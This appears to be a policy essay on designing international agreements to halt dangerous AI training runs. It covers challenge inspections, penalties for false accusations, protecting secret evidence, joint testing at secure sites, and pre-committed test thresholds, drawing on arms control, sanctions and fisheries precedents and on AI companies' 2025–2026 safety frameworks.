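| Possible penalties for abuse | Paying some of the cost | Paying for preparations, or losing for a time the right to request inspections or sit on the council |

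Under the chemical weapons rule, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, which better protects true warnings. The test-ban rule requires 30 votes to approve an inspection, about 59% of the council. This protects the accused better but could easily stop a justified inspection. The same share of the IAEA's 35-member board would be 21 votes, and the finding against Iran in June 2025 got only 19.

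For AI, the better rule depends on how intrusive the inspection is. An assessor could start a remote test of a named model unless a large majority objected, since the test would place little burden on the accused. A search of data centres for hidden training runs could expose far more secrets, so requiring a majority in favour would be reasonable.

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, although governments have often accused each other of having chemical weapons. The penalties for abusive requests are light, so they can't be the main reason states haven't made any. A state may fear that its rival will demand an inspection in return, or that it will have to reveal its intelligence sources. It may also prefer to leave its accusation unchecked, because inspectors could prove it wrong. Screening inspection requests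 does not prevent governments from making false accusations in public without requesting an inspection.

### Evidence and penalties that don't silence warnings

The test-ban treaty requires a request for an inspection to be based on technical information from the monitoring network or a state's own instruments. This would rule out a request based only on the word of an informant like Curveball. A similar rule for AI might do more harm than good because, unlike a nuclear test, a hidden model produces no seismic waves, and the best evidence that it exists may come from an employee. An AI agreement could accept such testimony if it named a particular model, site or training run that inspectors could check.

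Penalties can also deter honest accusers. Suppose a state gains V if inspectors confirm its charge and pays a penalty C if they find nothing. It will speak up only if its probability p of being proved right satisfies

p > C / (C + V).

If V and C are both $50 million, the state will stay silent unless it is more than 50% sure. It would report a suspicion with a 19% chance of being right only if the penalty, C, were less than about $12 million. Yet if a missed trigger would cost the world $100 billion, a 19% suspicion is well worth a $30 million test. Because inspectors sometimes miss what they are looking for, a state can also be right about a model and still have to pay the penalty.

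A state should be penalized for making an allegation in bad faith, not for being wrong. Bad faith would include inventing evidence, withholding evidence known to point the other way, or repeating, without new evidence, a charge that inspectors had already tested. Proving bad faith is difficult, so some abusers would escape punishment, but that seems better than discouraging governments from reporting a real problem they aren't sure about.

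Fines also do little to deter the states most likely to abuse the system. The United States or China would hardly notice a $50 million fine, while a small country might never risk one. A one-year ban on requesting inspections would hurt a large power more, but it could also keep a true warning from reaching the assessor. A banned state should still be able to submit evidence, and the assessor should decide whether to act on it.

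A deadline for evidence would help with accusations that nobody can check. A government that accuses another of crossing a threshold could have 30 days to give its evidence to the assessor. If it gives none, the assessor would publicly record the charge as unsupported. The 30 days should start from the accusation, not the alleged crossing, because a whistleblower may come forward years later. But if a government held its evidence for a long time before making the accusation, the assessor should ask why, especially if inspectors could have checked the charge when the evidence was new.

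## Opening the evidence to scrutiny without exposing secrets

If only the assessor sees an accuser's evidence or a developer's private test results, everyone else has to trust the assessor's reading of them. Publishing everything would let outsiders check a finding, but it could also teach them how to build the dangerous capability or show a rival how a government spies on it. The parties therefore have to decide which evidence to release, to whom and when.

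### What outsiders can catch

In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and cited an internal survey about the use of the model. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that Anthropic's summary of the survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and too coarse to show much. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see how its opinion changed.

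Omissions matter more when a model is close to a threshold. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic claimed that AI had sped up its research substantially but had not yet doubled its pace. As Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company was more hesitant in the private version, giving a central estimate slightly under a factor of two and adding that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Under a halt agreement, such a disagreement could decide whether training stopped, yet someone with only the public version could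 not have known how close the models were to the threshold.

Outsiders can also repeat a published test, though only on models they can use. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face pointed out that they may need the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Solaiman added that the software around a model, or harness, can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Other testers would therefore struggle to reproduce a score if the assessor published it without describing the harness.

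Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, makes a broader case for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that companies mostly learn about each other's safety work from published material, and that outside scientists would weigh the risks differently from employees, who gain more from moving fast. Published evidence also makes it easier to judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only their verdicts, a company can pick a friendly evaluator without anyone being able to tell.

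Having many outside reviewers can make up for their limited access. Suppose each outside team has a 10% chance of spotting a particular error. Twenty teams working independently will find it 88% of the time. Three reviewers with full access, each with a 30% chance, will find it 66% of the time, and matching the outside teams would take six.

### Why some evidence has to stay secret

An assessor can disclose that a model gave dangerous help, but it shouldn't publish the conversation. Prompts that got a model to explain how to make a weapon would work for anyone else who wanted that explanation.

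Commercial secrets are harder to judge. In November a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to hand over the unredacted text, saying the missing information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and said the company was still assessing this trade-off.

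Anthropic's reason is plausible. Evidence about how a company doubled its speed could easily help a competitor do the same, which someone worried about fast progress would want to prevent. But the same secrecy protects the company's lead, and an outsider can't tell how much of the redacted material is dangerous. METR did not endorse the company's reasoning. It wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa).

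States also have a reason to keep results secret, because rivals can use published scores to judge how far ahead or behind they are. A state that learned it was catching up faster than it had thought would have a new reason to delay the halt.

Governments also hide evidence to protect the people and machines that collect it. A state may want to expose another's violation of an agreement but stay silent because the proof would reveal a spy or the quality of its satellites. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this the disclosure dilemma. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), they argue that an international body can solve this problem if it keeps secrets well, since it can act on the information without passing it on. In their data on intelligence given to the IAEA, states shared more after the agency improved its protection of secrets, and the number of suspected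 nuclear facilities fell.

In February 1993, American officials showed satellite pictures of North Korea to the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency in a closed session. The agency's reforms may not be the only reason governments became more willing to share intelligence with it, because they came just after the Cold War ended and inspectors uncovered Iraq's weapons programme. Carnegie and Carson warn that secret sharing gives influence to the states that know the most. The United States can choose which pictures to hand over, and an assessor that can't publish them can't ask outsiders what is missing. An AI assessor should accept secret intelligence as a reason to test a particular model, but it should base its finding on the test results.

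### What to publish

A promise of "transparency" is too vague for a treaty, because publishing a test method carries very different risks from publishing a private argument between experts. The table lists a suggested rule for each part of the record.

| Part of the record | Publish | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Design of the test, pass mark, tools and number of attempts | Exact questions, and prompts that would help someone misuse a model |
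| Results | Whether the model crossed the threshold, how certain that is and which tests disagreed | The model's dangerous answers and details of its training |
| Votes | Each state's vote and its reasons, on the same day | Names of experts whom a government might punish |
| Deliberations | A summary of the main arguments | The full transcript, for some years |

A state's vote on whether to halt training contains no technical secrets, so governments have little excuse for hiding it. Test results are the hardest to separate into public and secret parts, because the details that make a finding convincing are often the ones that would help a competitor.

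Anyone who redacts evidence should at least have to disclose that they did. METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed it to say whether the company had redacted anything and whether any finding relied heavily on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a review published earlier in the year, METR (2026) had compared Anthropic's redacted report with the original and judged how much the company had removed and whether its stated reasons were good. A halt agreement should adopt both practices because they show readers how much evidence is missing, even though readers still can't check it.

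### What happened when the Federal Reserve opened its transcripts

Experts may argue differently once they know the public will read what they said. The best evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates. Its staff recorded the meetings to write the minutes, and most members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, the members learned that transcripts going back many years still existed. The Federal Reserve agreed to publish them with a five-year delay.

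This gave researchers an unusually good comparison, because they could read what members had said when members thought nobody would ever see it. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, 2008) found that members became less willing to disagree aloud with the interest rate proposals of the chairman, Alan Greenspan, once they knew their words would be published.

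In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat looked for good effects of publicity as well as bad ones. They used software to sort the members' words into topics, and compared new members with experienced ones. New members have more of a reputation to make, so publicity should change their behaviour more. After 1993, new members came better prepared, covering more topics and citing more figures when the committee discussed the economy. But when it turned to setting interest rates, they joined in less and talked more like Greenspan.

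Comparing new members with experienced ones makes this study more convincing than a simple before-and-after comparison, because a calmer economy or Greenspan's growing prestige could also have reduced dissent. Hansen and colleagues also measured whose topics other members later took up. By that measure, new members gained influence after 1993, which suggests that the better preparation mattered more than the conformity. Neither study shows that the committee set better interest rates.

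An AI panel could lose more from conformity. In the earlier example, nine independent experts who were each right 70% of the time identified 90% of dangerous models. If four of them copied the chair, the chair and those four would always form a majority, so the panel would be right only as often as the chair, 70% of the time. If publicity also made everyone prepare better, so that each expert was right 75% of the time, a panel of independent experts would identify 95% of dangerous models, but a panel with four members copying the chair would still identify only 75%.

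A panel can get its experts to prepare, with less copying of one another, by having each write down an estimate and reasons before anyone speaks. It could publish those statements with the finding and keep the discussion private, so that members could change their minds without embarrassment. Delaying publication of the discussion would not be enough, since the Federal Reserve's members became more cautious even though their words would not be published for five years. Experts would probably be even more cautious if a government could ruin their careers.

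### Who controlled the evidence in 2026

Outside evaluators saw far more of the leading companies' secrets in 2026 than before, but the companies kept considerable control over what became public. OpenAI had let outsiders test early versions of its models since the launch of GPT-4. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

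The terms then varied from one arrangement to the next.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators could see | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's work on misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto publication or redact anything |
| METR's study of AI-assisted research at Anthropic, August to October | Internal data and interviews with staff | Redact any non-public information |
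| Six METR staff inside Anthropic, on terms announced in October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Redact within set categories, but not veto findings |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors, announced in November | Material within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Strict terms on paper do not always lead to more redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under the harshest terms in the table for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic removed nothing. But they had read only a report that Anthropic had written. For the much deeper study of AI-assisted research, METR's staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews without taking payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving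 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They learned many more secrets, so Anthropic had many more to remove. Counting redactions is therefore a poor way to compare companies, because a company that shows its evaluators less will have less to redact.

The October terms are better because they don't let the company suppress a finding by vetoing it. But EconoTimes notes that Anthropic still decides what falls into the protected categories, so the terms also need a neutral referee for redactions. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their access and independence. That proposal would be a good place to include a referee.

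Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that OpenAI's Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's offer. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study AI models. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can ask them to delay publication, and evaluators who depend on the company for access may find that hard to refuse. A halt agreement should set a maximum delay, perhaps two weeks, and let the assessor tell the parties its conclusion immediately.

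### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator with a desk and a laptop still depends on employees who are willing to explain things. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" but did not give details. It said an investigation had found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

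The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's stated reason for the firing was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which the company itself had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' open letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing any material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

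The letter went to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). It warned that talk about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

Outsiders can't settle this dispute without knowing what the three shared and which policy it broke. A company must be able to punish employees who leak secrets, and an approved evaluator isn't automatically entitled to every document. But the dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. Employees who aren't sure what the rules allow will sensibly tell METR less than they could, and METR won't know what they left out.

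An agreement could list in advance the subjects that any employee may discuss with the assessor without permission, such as test results, safety incidents and the existence of unreleased models. If a company wanted to fire someone over a conversation with the assessor, an outside arbitrator could first check whether the subject was on the list.

### Checking evidence that stays secret

Several methods let suspicious parties check a secret without learning all of it. They fall between full publication and trusting one evaluator. Some are already in use, but not between rival states deciding whether to halt AI training.

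| Method | What exists | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared reviewers | Evaluators whom a company admits to its offices | Reviewers from rival states reading the same evidence |
| Joint testing | Joint tests by the American and British institutes in 2024 | American and Chinese testers at a shared secure site |
| Sealed predictions | The cryptography, which is in everyday use | Using it in halt decisions |
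| Checks that reveal only pass or fail | Prototypes for nuclear warheads | A version that states trust for AI models |

To set up a group of cleared reviewers, each side would name several experts and let the other side reject some of them. The rest would read the evidence in a guarded room without phones or copies. Each would then sign a short public statement on whether the evidence supported the finding. If American, Chinese and Brazilian reviewers all agreed, for example, a government would struggle to call the finding a trick by its rival. The state sharing the evidence would still take a risk, because reviewers can remember what they read, and their own governments will want to ask them about it.

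Anyone who collects secrets becomes a target for theft. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left open by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses. An assessor holding evidence from both American and Chinese developers would attract much more capable attackers.

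A secure site would let the evidence stay where it is while the parties test the model together. Scher and Thiergart describe most of the parts, and a test could run like this:

1. The developer brings the model's weights to the site in encrypted form.
2. Both sides read the test program and approve it.
3. A protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, unlocks the weights and runs only the approved program.
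4. The chip confirms that these are the same weights the developer uses in its own work.
5. The agreed result leaves the site, and both sides watch the staff erase everything else.

Nvidia's chips already offer such protected areas, though, as discussed earlier, these may not be secure against a determined state. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that work had to start early on data centres that both sides could trust. Physical access can partly replace the missing technology, since inspectors who can stand next to the machines don't have to trust the chips as much.

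The political obstacles may be just as large. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked possible agreements with rival states by difficulty. He considered a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses the most feasible, and tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body, harder. A joint test that could stop a training run would be harder still.

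Sealed predictions need much less cooperation. Suppose a developer expects its next model to score 62 on a test of dangerous ability. It combines that number with a long random string, runs them through a hash function (a program that turns any text into a short code) and publishes the code. After the test, it reveals the number and the string, and anyone can check that they produce the published code. The developer can't change its prediction after publishing the code, and nobody else can read the prediction before it is revealed. Without the random string, a rival could work out the prediction by trying all 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100.

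An accusing state could seal its evidence in the same way, to prove later that it had not altered the documents. Panel members could seal their estimates before a discussion. But sealing a statement doesn't prove it is true, and someone who seals ten different predictions can open only the one that turned out right. The assessor should therefore accept only one sealed prediction from each party and require everyone to open theirs on a fixed date.

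The option that reveals the least is a device that shows only whether a measurement passed a limit. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices for nuclear weapons from 1996 to 2002. They built prototypes that measured the plutonium in a sealed container and showed a green light if it exceeded an agreed amount and a red light if it did not. Inspectors would have learned nothing else about the warhead's design. The two countries never used the system. Each side had to worry that the other had rigged the equipment to give a false result or leak secrets.

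An AI version could run a test inside a sealed computer and report only whether the score was above or below the threshold. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could examine a model and report on it without revealing anything else, though that depends on progress in AI that may not come. In either case, the parties would have to limit how many questions they asked. A state that could choose a new threshold each time would need only seven answers to find an exact whole-number score between 0 and 100, because each answer can rule out about half of the remaining numbers.

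A green light also doesn't show that the test was good. If a dangerous model scores below the limit because the testers used poor tools, the device will still show green. A state that wants to keep its exact score secret should therefore have to disclose more about the test method, including the tools, the time allowed and the number of attempts, so that outside experts can judge whether a low score means anything.

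## Fixing the tests and the consequences in advance

Knowing how a test works is little help if one side can change it after seeing the score. The parties can prevent this through pre-commitment, which means fixing the tests, thresholds and consequences before anyone knows whom they will hurt. But a party can accept such a rule in good faith and still resist it once it works against them.

### Why sincere promises fail

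In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why even a wise and honest government tends to break its own promises. In one of their examples, a government announces that it will build no flood defences on a flood plain. If people believed this, nobody would build houses there, and the defences would be unnecessary. But once a town stands on the plain, protecting it is better than letting it flood, so the government builds the defences. People foresee this and build the town. Kydland and Prescott called such a plan time-inconsistent, because it is the best plan when announced but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out.

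A halt has the same weakness. Suppose an agreement halts only models without adequate safeguards, and a developer can prepare these in advance for $2 billion. If it doesn't and its model crosses the threshold, a halt would cost the country $10 billion, including $6 billion for the developer. Letting training continue would cause expected harm of $8 billion, so the government does better to allow it. A developer that expects this will skip the safety work, leaving the country with the $8 billion of expected harm. If the halt were certain, the developer would spend the $2 billion to avoid losing $6 billion, and no halt would be necessary.

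A state can also turn against a halt agreement when it learns that the rule will apply to it rather than its rival. Suppose two states are equally likely to build the first dangerous model. A halt would cost the state that built it $10 billion and spare each state $8 billion in expected harm. Before they know which of them will build it, each expects to pay $5 billion and gain $8 billion, so both sign. The state that reaches the threshold would then pay $10 billion for the same $8 billion benefit, so it looks for a way out, even if its officials signed in good faith.

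Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should follow rules that are hard to change rather than decide case by case. Their argument applies strongly to a halt because developers decide how much safety work to do long before anyone finds that a model has crossed the threshold. But it depends on a government being able to bind itself, and no treaty can fully bind the United States or China. An agreement can only make breaking the rule slower, more visible and more damaging to the country that breaks it.

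### A protocol for one threshold

Take an agreement to halt any model that can take over a well-defended company network without human help. The parties could write the following into it:

1. Tests. A technical body keeps a stock of unpublished test networks. For each model, the assessor draws four of them by lot, and the model makes 25 attempts on each.
2. Elicitation. The testers get the model without its safeguards, the developer's best tools, at least 300 hours of skilled staff time and a fixed computing budget for each attempt. If the developer withholds any of this, the assessor records a crossing.
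3. Pass mark. The danger line is success in half of all attempts. To allow for chance, the assessor records a crossing if the model succeeds in more than 40 of its 100.
4. Retest. The developer can ask for one retest, by a different team, which must finish within 30 days. The assessor adds the new attempts to the old ones.
5. Deadline. The assessor publishes its finding within 60 days of receiving the model, including any retest.
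6. Default. The finding takes effect 14 days later unless members vote to overturn it.
7. Consequence. The developer stops training the model for 90 days, and no member starts a larger training run. Developers can keep selling older models and can do safety work on the halted one.
8. Release. Training resumes once the developer's safeguards pass an agreed test. If they haven't passed after 90 days, the halt continues for another 90 unless members vote to end it.

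These figures are only illustrations, but the parties have to agree on some figures, because anything they leave out will become an argument later.

Elicitation is easy to leave out. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed the first year of its own safety policy and found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best one. A model that succeeds in 10% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time, so its score could be 10% or 65% depending on how many attempts the rules allow. Anthropic had also finished one round of tests three days late, and it responded by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six. The delay did no harm, and the company used it to improve the tests, but a treaty shouldn't let the party being tested extend its own deadline.

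The pass mark needs a margin because chance can shift a score by ten points when a model makes only 100 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 50% will score 40 or less only about 3% of the time, so the rule catches nearly all such models. It also stops about 1% of models with a true rate of 30%, and a little under half of those with a true rate of 40%. Developers whose models are stopped at a true rate of 40% will complain, with some reason, that their models were below the danger line. Making 400 attempts would halve the margin, so the parties can make the rule fairer by testing more. However, attempts on the same network tend to succeed or fail together, so the real margin would be wider.

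Pooling the results stops a developer from gaining by asking for retests. With 200 attempts, the margin shrinks to about seven points and the mark rises to 43. A model exactly on the danger line still has only about a 3% chance of passing. If one clean result could cancel all the earlier ones, that chance would rise to 13% over five rounds.

A fixed-length retest also makes it safer to pause training during a dispute. Neither the developer nor a rival could gain more than a month by prolonging the dispute, so the parties could require a pause from the first bad score.

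A deadline does little unless missing it has consequences. Members of the Paris climate agreement faced no penalty for missing the February 2025 deadline to submit new plans, and Finke notes that only 57 of 194 had submitted theirs by September. Under the protocol, a developer that fails to hand over its tools gets the result it was trying to avoid, and the finding stays in force if the board fails to vote.

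The release test needs as much care as the first one. Finke describes research by Zou and colleagues in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours in total trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A small private team's failure to break the safeguards is therefore weak evidence that they will hold. An agreement could open the test to many more attackers and give them harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks, so that a success would not itself teach anyone to attack a network.

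### Snapback and the sanctions on Iran

The UN sanctions on Iran had a default much like the one in the sixth step. When the Security Council lifted its sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal, Western governments wanted to be able to restore them without a Russian or Chinese veto. Resolution 2231 therefore let any participant notify the Council that Iran was seriously violating the deal. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, or the old sanctions would "snap back". Because each permanent member could veto such a resolution, Britain or France could restore the sanctions alone.

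The procedure first caused trouble in August 2020, when the United States tried to use it two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members replied that the United States was no longer a participant, and the Council took no action.

Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. They offered to postpone the sanctions for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but the two sides did not reach a deal. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four of the nine votes it needed. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

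The default therefore worked as its designers intended, and Russia and China could not veto the return of sanctions. But the decision to start the procedure was still political. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, and the three European governments waited six years, until about seven weeks before their power to restore the sanctions was due to expire. They waited partly because they hoped for a negotiated settlement and feared that Iran would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The all-or-nothing consequence probably made them more reluctant, and a state would also be reluctant to lodge a complaint that started a complete halt. In the protocol, a test score starts the procedure, so no government has to accuse another.

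Snapback also gave no court or neutral official the authority to rule on whether a government had used it correctly. Iran, Russia and China called the European notice void, arguing that the Europeans had broken their own promises under the deal and had not completed its dispute procedure. The Europeans replied that they had started that procedure in January 2020. Each government acted on its own reading, and Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions. An AI agreement should name somebody to certify, within a day or two, that the assessor ran the tests as written and that the deadline has passed. A government could still disobey, but it would find it harder to present its disobedience as a legal disagreement.

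### Catch limits set by formula

Countries that share a fish stock have a similar problem. Each gains from a catch limit that is too high, but all lose if the stock collapses. Some have agreed on a formula that sets the total catch from scientific data, so ministers have less to bargain over each year.

The best example is southern bluefin tuna, a valuable fish caught by several countries. In the late 1990s Australia, Japan and New Zealand could not agree on a total catch, and in 1999 Australia and New Zealand took Japan to an international tribunal over its extra "experimental" fishing. In 2011 the commission that manages the stock adopted a formula that sets the total catch for three years at a time and can change it by no more than 3,000 tonnes. Governments have largely followed the formula since. They departed from it early on mainly by phasing in the first increase more slowly than it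 allowed. The breeding stock has recovered from about 5% of its original size to about 23%.

The formula accounts for only part of the improvement, because governments had already cut the catch in 2009, and monitoring had improved after investigators concluded that Japan had caught far more than it reported. That episode also showed that a party can distort the data any formula depends on. The original formula relied partly on the catch rates of Japanese boats. A newer version also uses genetic tagging of young fish and counts of related fish, which no single fleet controls. An AI protocol could similarly combine tests by different teams with records of what a model has done in real use.

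Before adopting the formula, scientists ran it on computer simulations of many possible fish stocks to see how it would perform if their assumptions were wrong. Negotiators could similarly test a draft protocol on past AI models, which would expose badly chosen pass marks before they stopped anyone's training. But the results would also show each state how soon its own models were likely to reach the threshold, which could make it harder to agree on a fair rule.

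The example of European cod is much less encouraging. From 2008 an EU plan required large automatic cuts in fishing when stocks were low. In December 2012, with another round of cuts approaching, ministers amended the plan to let themselves depart from it. The EU's highest court struck down the amendment three years later because the ministers had bypassed the European Parliament. By then the ministers had already set several years of quotas. This is a clear case of time inconsistency, because their governments had accepted the rule and then changed it when it began to cost their fishing fleets too much.

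A formula also does little to settle a dispute about shares. Countries fishing for mackerel in the north-east Atlantic have often accepted the total catch that scientists recommended, then claimed shares that added up to far more than that total. A halt raises the same difficulty if the leader and the follower disagree about who should be ahead when training stops.

### What AI companies did with their own triggers

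AI companies have also bound themselves in advance, and their record is the closest evidence available. According to Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment, OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework rated dangers from "low" to "critical". OpenAI would release only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and continue developing only those at "high" or below. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the company's policy since 2023 as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under the original text, which PC Gamer quotes, Anthropic might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

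OpenAI loosened its rule in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The Decoder adds that OpenAI could adjust its requirements after a rival's release only if overall risk did not rise. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them and clearer guidance for staff.

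*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, praised the new version's clearer structure but objected that it was a weak commitment because it didn't state how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that it covered only dangers that people had already identified and could measure. The exception for rivals seems the more serious problem for a halt, because if every company has one, the least careful developer effectively sets the rule for all of them.

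Anthropic made a smaller change in May 2025, when it first had to apply its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. It narrowed the security standard that came with them. The old standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats Anthropic had to defend against. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and such people are certainly difficult to defend against. But it relaxed the standard in the same month it first had to meet it, as Kydland and Prescott would have predicted.

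The larger change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the policy and gave up its promise to pause alone. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but those results were ambiguous too, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company could not meet some of the later requirements by itself. A RAND report had called the highest security level it considered "currently not possible".

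Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a further reason. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic admits that this "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It now publishes recommendations for the whole industry alongside more modest plans of its own, and promises to follow the recommendations where it can be confident that the other relevant developers do too. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition".

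*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, called version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy the most significant update to the policy so far. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was basically replacing hard commitments with arguments that it found reasonable itself. He still thought that breaking a promise openly was better than breaking it silently later.

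Anthropic's argument about rivals is a good reason not to promise an unconditional pause, but a weaker reason to give up all fixed triggers. A company could promise to stop whenever the others do, and an international halt would meet that condition. The ambiguity of the tests is harder to fix. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its latest model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that the judgement was becoming more subjective than it would like.

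Even small clarifications can matter near a threshold. In April 2026 Anthropic specified that "doubling the rate of progress" meant progress in AI abilities, not the productivity of its researchers. Doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double progress, so the threshold is probably harder to reach under this reading. Anthropic said the edit did not significantly change the policy, and the new wording is more precise. But by August its own estimate was just under a factor of two, so the choice of reading could have decided whether the threshold had been reached.

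OpenAI came closest that summer to a real pause triggered by a model's capabilities. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its coming Astra model and paused some of the work, according to Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited this evidence and the Hugging Face attack as signs of growing risk. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release.

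This was better than critics of voluntary promises might have expected, because OpenAI slowed down on a suspicion without waiting for proof. But it was rewriting the framework at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) explained that models were reaching thresholds that OpenAI had mostly imagined in 2023. A framework that old may well have needed rewriting, but a developer is least able to judge its own rules fairly while one of its models is crossing a threshold. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of this kind. That would put the burden of proof on the developer, though OpenAI called a complete safety case an aspiration.

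Anthropic announced a pause of its own on 30 November. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) also described a delay to training, but *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a delay to release and to use by employees. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the pause and that the company would extend it if it was "not satisfied" with its progress by January. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors evidently didn't expect the delay to do the company serious harm.

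A company can therefore pause without a binding rule, and both companies deserve some credit for doing so. But these pauses lasted weeks, and each company decided for itself when to stop and resume. The fixed triggers worked while they were easy to follow. Anthropic met its ASL-3 requirements at what it called reasonable cost, and it dropped its promise to pause even if other developers did not before that promise became hard to keep.

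An agreement could make such revisions safer by delaying them. Members of Congress can raise their own pay, but under the American constitution the raise takes effect only after the next election. Similarly, a change to a test or a pass mark could apply only to models whose training starts at least six months later. The agreement could allow faster changes in an emergency, but only to tighten a rule.

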